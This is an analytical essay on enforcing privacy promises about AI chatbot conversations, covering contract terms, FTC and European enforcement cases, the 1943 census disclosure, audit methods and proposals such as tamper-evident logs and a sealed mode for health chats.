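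- get the pharmacy's authorisation before bringing in a subcontractor, and answer for what the subcontractor does
- delete or return the data when the service ends, as the pharmacy chooses
- supply the information needed to check compliance, and allow audits and inspections.

A separate article requires the provider to report a data breach to the pharmacy without undue delay. If the provider starts choosing its own purposes for the questions, the law treats it as a controller, and it must justify the new use itself. Christakis calls such constraints real safeguards in *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*.

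Audit rights are narrower in practice than on paper. A provider with thousands of customers won't let each one inspect its systems, so it usually offers a report from an auditor it has hired. Contracts that allow on-site inspection tend to require long notice and make the customer pay.

A zero data retention (ZDR) agreement goes further, because it governs whether a copy exists at all. But some features need storage to work, and in 2025 OpenAI's developer documentation listed uploaded files, batch jobs and fine-tuning among those that could not run under ZDR. A developer at the pharmacy could add a file upload to the chatbot and create stored copies without realising it. Providers also make exceptions for legal duties and some safety checks. The customer usually cannot confirm that the provider deleted anything, and planted links showed a lab keeping parts of prompts marked ZDR.

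Damages are often the weakest part of a contract. Many business contracts cap the provider's liability at the fees paid over the previous twelve months. If the pharmacy pays €40,000 a year and has a 10% chance of catching a misuse, the provider's expected damages are at most €4,000. Large customers can negotiate a higher cap for data breaches, and losing a large customer may hurt the provider more than any damages.

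### What a consumer gets

If the woman asks about lithium through her own account, the provider is the controller and Article 28 gives her no rights against it. She has no right to audit the company or to object to a new subcontractor. She accepted terms that the provider can change, and several providers changed theirs in 2025 and 2026. OpenAI's US terms in force in 2025 limited its liability to $100 or a year's fees, whichever was greater, and sent most disputes to individual arbitration.

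European law gives her more. She can ask for her data, object to some uses and claim compensation, even for distress. But to get compensation she has to show that she suffered some damage, and she may never learn that her data was misused. Most consumers therefore depend on a public authority to enforce the law on everyone's behalf.

### Twitter's phone numbers

The clearest American case of data reuse involves Twitter. According to the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, Twitter began asking users in 2013 for a phone number or email address to secure their accounts. It used these details to reset passwords and verify logins, but it also matched them against customer lists that advertisers uploaded, so that a shop could aim ads at its existing customers. More than 140 million people provided their details between 2014 and 2019, and Twitter did not tell them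 about the advertising when it asked.

In May 2022 Twitter agreed to pay $150 million, a little over a dollar for each affected user and about 3% of its 2021 revenue. The settlement also banned it from profiting from the data and required it to notify users, limit employees' access to personal data and run a privacy programme with outside assessments.

The FTC could obtain a penalty only because Twitter was already under a 2011 order about its security. The agency can't fine a company for a first violation, as Bloomberg Law's *Twitter Agrees to Pay $150 Million to Settle FTC Data Probe* (2022) explains. An assistant provider with no earlier order would therefore normally face an order for its first violation, and a fine only if it broke that order. Some narrower laws, such as the one on children's data, allow penalties for a first violation.

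Users who sued over the same conduct got nothing. X Corp.'s *Petition to Reopen and Set Aside* (2026) recounts *Yeh v. Twitter*, in which a California appeals court held in January 2026 that Twitter's privacy policy had openly listed advertising as a use of phone numbers. The state's supreme court agreed in March to review only the question of who may sue. The FTC had focused on what Twitter told people when it asked for their numbers, while the appeals court relied on a long policy that few of them would have read. If other courts follow the appeals court, a provider could protect itself from its users' claims by listing every purpose it might want.

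X Corp., formerly Twitter, petitioned to have the 2022 order lifted, or ended by December 2026 instead of lasting 20 years. It describes Twitter as "a company that no longer exists", since Elon Musk bought it in October 2022 and the executives responsible have left. It says compliance has cost nearly $17 million and that it has answered more than 200 demand letters. It also says the misuse was an engineering mistake that Twitter found and disclosed itself, and that advertisers never received the phone numbers. TechFreedom (2026), a think tank sceptical of regulation, finds merit in many of these points and sees no good reason for such orders to last 20 years by default.

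Opponents answer that Musk bought a company whose order was already public. According to a letter from Senator Markey's office, the commissioners approved the order unanimously five months before the sale, and the two Republicans among them praised it. Check My Ads (2026), a group that monitors the advertising industry, argues that X's current leadership makes oversight more necessary. The FTC (2026) took public comments until 2 July and said it would then vote, but it had announced no decision by early December.

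X has a fair point about how long the rules last, since few rules written in 2022 will suit the technology of 2042. Its argument about ownership is much weaker, because if a sale and a change of staff could end a privacy duty, any provider could escape its promises by being bought.

### Orders to delete a model

A fine alone lets a company keep whatever it built from the data, so the FTC has sometimes ordered companies to destroy the resulting models or algorithms. Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, used customers' pictures to develop face recognition and kept the pictures of people who had closed their accounts. Under a 2021 settlement it had to delete those pictures and the face recognition models it had developed with users' photos. In 2022 WW, formerly Weight Watchers, had to destroy algorithms derived from children's data. In 2023 Amazon paid $25 million over children's recordings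 kept by its voice assistant, Alexa, and agreed not to train on data it should have deleted.

This remedy fits misuse in training better than a fine, because it removes the gain. But none of these orders applied to a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train and is used by millions of people every day. A regulator might hesitate to impose it on such a model over a small share of the training data, and the provider might already have used the model to help train its successor.

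In January 2024 FTC staff warned companies that sell access to AI models that they must keep their promises about customer data wherever they make them, including in advertising, and could be ordered to delete models if they did not. In February staff warned that a company could be acting unfairly or deceptively if it quietly rewrites its terms of service to allow AI training and applies them to data it already holds. The agency had taken that position since 2004, when it brought a case against the seller of the *Hooked on Phonics* reading course. The warnings describe how staff interpret existing law and create no new duties.

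The agency has since changed direction. In December 2025 it set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing tool that could help people write false reviews. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025) reports that the FTC cited President Trump's AI Action Plan and found that the original complaint had not supported a violation. The case did not concern privacy, but X now cites the same plan. According to Law360's *FTC Chucks Biden-Era Health App Breach Notification Rule*, the FTC has also rescinded a policy that required health apps to warn users about breaches of their medical data. A promise that depends on the FTC is more credible under some administrations than others.

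### European fines, levied and paid

European regulators can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover for a first violation. Collecting the fines has been harder, as five large or relevant cases show.

| Regulator and company | Fine | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, OpenAI | €15 million (2024) | Annulled in March 2026 |
| Italy, Character.AI | €158,000 (2026) | Announced in July |
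| Ireland, LinkedIn | €310 million (2024) | Supreme Court to hear preliminary issues |
| Ireland, Google | €403 million (2026) | Google challenged it in November |
| Luxembourg, Amazon | €746 million (2021) | Annulled in March 2026; regulator to reassess |

Italy's case against OpenAI came closest to dealing with chats. ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* reports that the regulator fined the company after finding that it had trained ChatGPT on personal data "without having an adequate legal basis" and had not told people enough about it. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate.

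The Court of Rome annulled the Italian regulator's order against OpenAI on 18 March 2026 without deciding whether the allegations were true. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains the reasoning. Under the GDPR, the regulator in the country where a company has its main EU establishment leads cross-border cases. Ireland's regulator recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as such an establishment in February 2024, nine months before the Italian decision. Italy argued that the violations happened before then. The court held that jurisdiction depends on whether a final decision already exists when the company gains its establishment, so Italy should have passed the file to Ireland, where the allegations remain open.

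Even if Italy's fine had survived, it would not have settled whether a provider may train on chats. According to the law firm's list, the articles Italy relied on cover legal basis, transparency, age checks and the failure to notify a data breach. They do not include Article 5(1)(b), the rule on purpose limitation.

Italy still acts against companies based elsewhere. It fined Character.AI for inadequate information to users, late paperwork and weak protection of minors, the Italian news agency Radiocor reported. The fine is small enough that a company might treat it as a cost of doing business.

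Ireland supervises many of the largest technology companies, and its courts must confirm each fine before a company has to pay. The country's Data Protection Commission has levied about €4.5 billion in total and collected barely €20 million, less than half of one percent (The Irish Times, *Why it may take years for Google to pay*, 2026). Google's fine over users' location data followed complaints from consumer groups and came with six months to change its practices (Stanciuc, *Ireland’s data watchdog has fined Google €403M over location data*, 2026). Seven weeks later, Google challenged the fine in the High Court (O’Loughlin, *Google launches challenge to €403m data protection fine in High Court*, 2026). LinkedIn has been contesting its fine for two years, and the dispute is still over preliminary issues (The Irish Times, *Supreme Court to hear appeal on preliminary issues arising in LinkedIn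 challenge*, 2026).

Delay makes a fine cheaper, even if the company eventually pays it in full. If Google had to pay €403 million in six years, and its money earned 8% a year in the meantime, the fine would be equivalent to about €254 million today. The chance that a court annuls the fine lowers the expected cost further.

Regulators have done better when they intervened early. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) points out that Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023 led OpenAI to add a privacy notice, a training opt-out and age checks within weeks. In 2024 Ireland persuaded Meta to pause training on Europeans' public posts for almost a year, and took X to court until it agreed to permanently stop using such posts for Grok. Those interventions changed what companies did with data, which no fine on an AI provider has clearly done. But they produced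 no ruling that other providers can use to work out what the law requires. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes five years of supervising AI in this way, with headings for transparency, legal basis and data minimisation but none for purpose limitation.

### What an auditor could inspect

A regulator who gains access to a company's systems still has to find out where the data went, and sometimes the company doesn't know. In a 2021 internal memo that later leaked, privacy engineers at Facebook warned that they could not confidently make commitments such as "we will not use X data for Y purpose". The company's systems had copied and combined data for years without recording what each piece was for.

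Meta has since built a system called Policy Zones, which it described publicly in 2024. Applied to the lithium question, it would work roughly like this:

1. Engineers label the table that stores chats with its permitted purposes, say "answering" and "safety".
2. Any program that reads the table runs under the same restriction.
3. When the program tries to write a result somewhere, the system checks the destination. If that is an advertising table without a matching label, the system blocks the write and records the attempt.
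4. If the destination is permitted, it takes on the label too, so the restriction follows each copy.

Purpose labels are meant to stop misuse like Twitter's. X blames the misuse on "back-end engineering decisions that failed to adequately segregate data". Labeling the phone numbers "account security" would have blocked the advertising program from using them.

An auditor could inspect the labels, the record of blocked attempts and, above all, the list of exceptions. Exceptions are unavoidable. For example, a company may need to remove the label from a total calculated across millions of users before publishing it, and somebody has to decide whether a model trained on labelled chats keeps the label. A company could follow its own system perfectly and still misuse chats if it gave them the wrong label at the start.

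Ordinary security audits rarely examine purpose limitation. They mostly use sampling to check whether the company has suitable controls and whether those controls operate. Suppose staff made 10,000 requests to read chats last year and 50 of them were improper. An auditor who checks 25 at random has about a 12% chance of picking at least one of the 50. She then has to recognise it as improper from a form on which the employee gave the reason for the request.

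Sampling also can't detect a use of data that no control describes. Twitter's 2011 order already required an independent assessment of its security programme every two years, yet the advertising use continued for about five years under it. X says Twitter discovered the problem itself. The assessors' job was to check whether outsiders could break in, but the advertising team already had access to the data.

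The 2022 order widened the assessment to privacy. X's assessor, FTI Consulting, reviewed documents, interviewed staff and tested samples, and found no material noncompliance over the two years to May 2025. This is better evidence than a company's own word, though X chose the firm, with the FTC's approval, and paid it. The previous assessor, EY, had resigned in early 2023.

### A promise written into law

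A law should be harder to break than a privacy policy, since a company can quickly rewrite its own policy. The US census is a good test of this because its promise of confidentiality is old and officials have mostly taken it seriously.

In 1910 President Taft proclaimed that nobody could be harmed by answering the census, but the statute behind his proclamation protected businesses' answers and not individuals'. Anderson and Seltzer (2009), in *Federal Statistical Confidentiality and Business Data*, report that during the First World War officials decided the proclamation lacked the force of law and used people's answers to prosecute men who had not registered for the draft. In the 1920s the Census Bureau gave tax officials children's ages so that they could enforce a tax on child labour.

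By 1940 a statute protected individuals' census answers as well. In March 1942 Congress set that protection aside. Section 1402 of the Second War Powers Act let the Commerce Secretary pass individual records to other agencies for use in the war. The change applied even to the answers people had already given in 1940.

On 4 August 1943 the Treasury Secretary, Henry Morgenthau, asked for the names and locations of everyone of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area. The Secret Service, then part of his department, cited a threat against President Roosevelt by a man who was by then in hospital with schizophrenia. The Census Bureau supplied the list within seven days, according to Scientific American's *The U.S. Census Bureau Gave Up Names of Japanese-Americans in WW II*, and HeraldNet reports that it covered 79 people. William Seltzer thought the speed suggested a well-established procedure.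 That is plausible, but it doesn't prove there were other lists.

For decades the Bureau maintained that it had never released individual records, and may have believed this, because it had no record of any release. In 2007, Margo Anderson and Seltzer found the memos in the files of the Commerce Department's chief clerk. The Bureau had separately given officials city-block totals showing where Japanese Americans lived, and releasing those caused harm even though they named no one.

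Congress restored confidentiality in 1947, and census officials now review anything they give to other agencies. Statutory protection has held well in most years, and far better than a company's terms would, but it failed, lawfully, under the pressure it was most needed to resist. Another safeguard is to destroy the data. When a congressional committee threatened in the 1920s to subpoena car makers' confidential data, the labour statistics commissioner, Ethelbert Stewart, is said to have replied that he would burn it first.

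### Clauses that outsiders could check

Each of these failures suggests a term that a large customer, a consumer group or a legislator could demand from an assistant provider.

| Clause | How an outsider could check it |
|---|---|
| The provider uses chats only for purposes on a short, specific list | Compare the list with the labels in the provider's systems |
| Every reading of a chat goes into a log that nobody can quietly alter | Recalculate the log's hashes |
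| An inspector the provider did not choose may visit and pick the samples | Read the inspector's published findings |
| Each affected person receives a fixed sum for a breach | Multiply the sum by the number of people |
| New terms never apply to old chats | Compare each chat's date with the terms it is used under |
| All of these duties bind any buyer of the company or its data | Read the sale contract |

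The log works by chaining. Whenever an employee or program reads a chat, the system writes an entry with the time, the reader and the purpose, then hashes the entry together with the hash before it:

hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

The provider sends the latest hash from its access log to an outside body every day. If somebody later deletes entry 500, the hashes from that entry onward change and no longer match the outside body's copies. A log like this would have preserved a trace of the 1943 list. It can't record access that bypasses it, so the inspector also has to check that there is no other way to reach the chats.

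Fixed damages let people whose chats were misused recover money even when a court can't measure their loss, which is often the case. At €500 per person, misuse affecting a million people would cost €500 million, which could deter a provider even if discovery were unlikely. Illinois has had a comparable law for fingerprints and face scans since 2008. It allows $1,000 to $5,000 for a violation, and Facebook paid $650 million to settle a case about tagging faces in photos. But fixed damages can also become excessive. After a court ruled that each scan counted separately, the burger chain White Castle estimated that it could owe $17 billion, and in 2024 the legislature limited the sum to one award per person.

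A company's privacy duties can already survive its sale. When the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, the FTC's chairman insisted that any buyer should be bound by the company's privacy promises, and the buyer agreed to honour them.

### Sealed chats and a duty of loyalty

Christakis proposes attaching such rules to a separate "Sealed Mode" for subjects such as health, in which the provider doesn't train on chats, show ads, or use the chats to choose ads elsewhere. The assistant could still remember the woman's lithium, but only within that mode. Staff could read a chat only in defined exceptional cases, and unalterable logs and periodic independent reviews would show whether they had. Temporary chats mostly limit how long a conversation is kept, and they lack the continuity that someone with a long illness needs.

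He leaves open who would oversee this. The provider could declare that it complies, as companies now do with end-to-end encryption, an independent body could certify it, or a data protection authority could award a seal. Articles 42 and 43 of the GDPR already provide for certification. He considers some independent check essential, since otherwise the mode would be only a marketing label. People also reveal illnesses while asking about work or holidays, so the user would have to notice in time to switch to the sealed area, or software would have to read the chat to decide where it belonged.

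Supporters of fiduciary duties want to regulate the relationship between provider and user rather than the data. A fiduciary, such as a doctor or lawyer, must put the client's interests ahead of their own. Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, has argued for a decade that companies entrusted with sensitive data should owe users a similar duty. Jennifer King, whose study compared six developers' policies, told Congress in November 2025 that general-purpose chatbots have no such responsibility, as Christakis notes. The duty would cover abuses that a list of purposes can miss. If a provider's terms included "advertising", it could use the lithium question to sell a mood-tracking app without breaching its contract, whereas a doctor who did the same would be betraying a patient.

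The best-known objection came in 2019 from the legal scholars David Pozen and Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC during the Twitter case. They argued that directors of an American company already owe duties to its shareholders, and that a company funded by advertising can't easily put users first without giving up its business. Courts would also have to work out what loyalty means for a product that answers questions on everything. These objections apply less to an assistant funded by subscriptions, because the provider's income doesn't depend on exploiting what users reveal.

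The main objection to nearly all these proposals is their cost. A large company could absorb X's $17 million over four years, but the same expense would put many small ones out of business, so a rule could set lighter duties for companies below a certain number of users. That would leave gaps, because a small therapy app may hold more secrets per user than a search engine.

Inspection also creates security risks, because every inspector is another person who could leak chats, and a log of which employee read whose conversation, and why, is itself worth stealing. The log can use codes in place of names and leave out the text of the chats. Inspectors can do much of their work with invented accounts, by mentioning a made-up illness in a chat and tracing it through the provider's systems. But someone outside the company would have to read the real conversations that a safety filter flagged to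 judge whether reviewers were right to open them.
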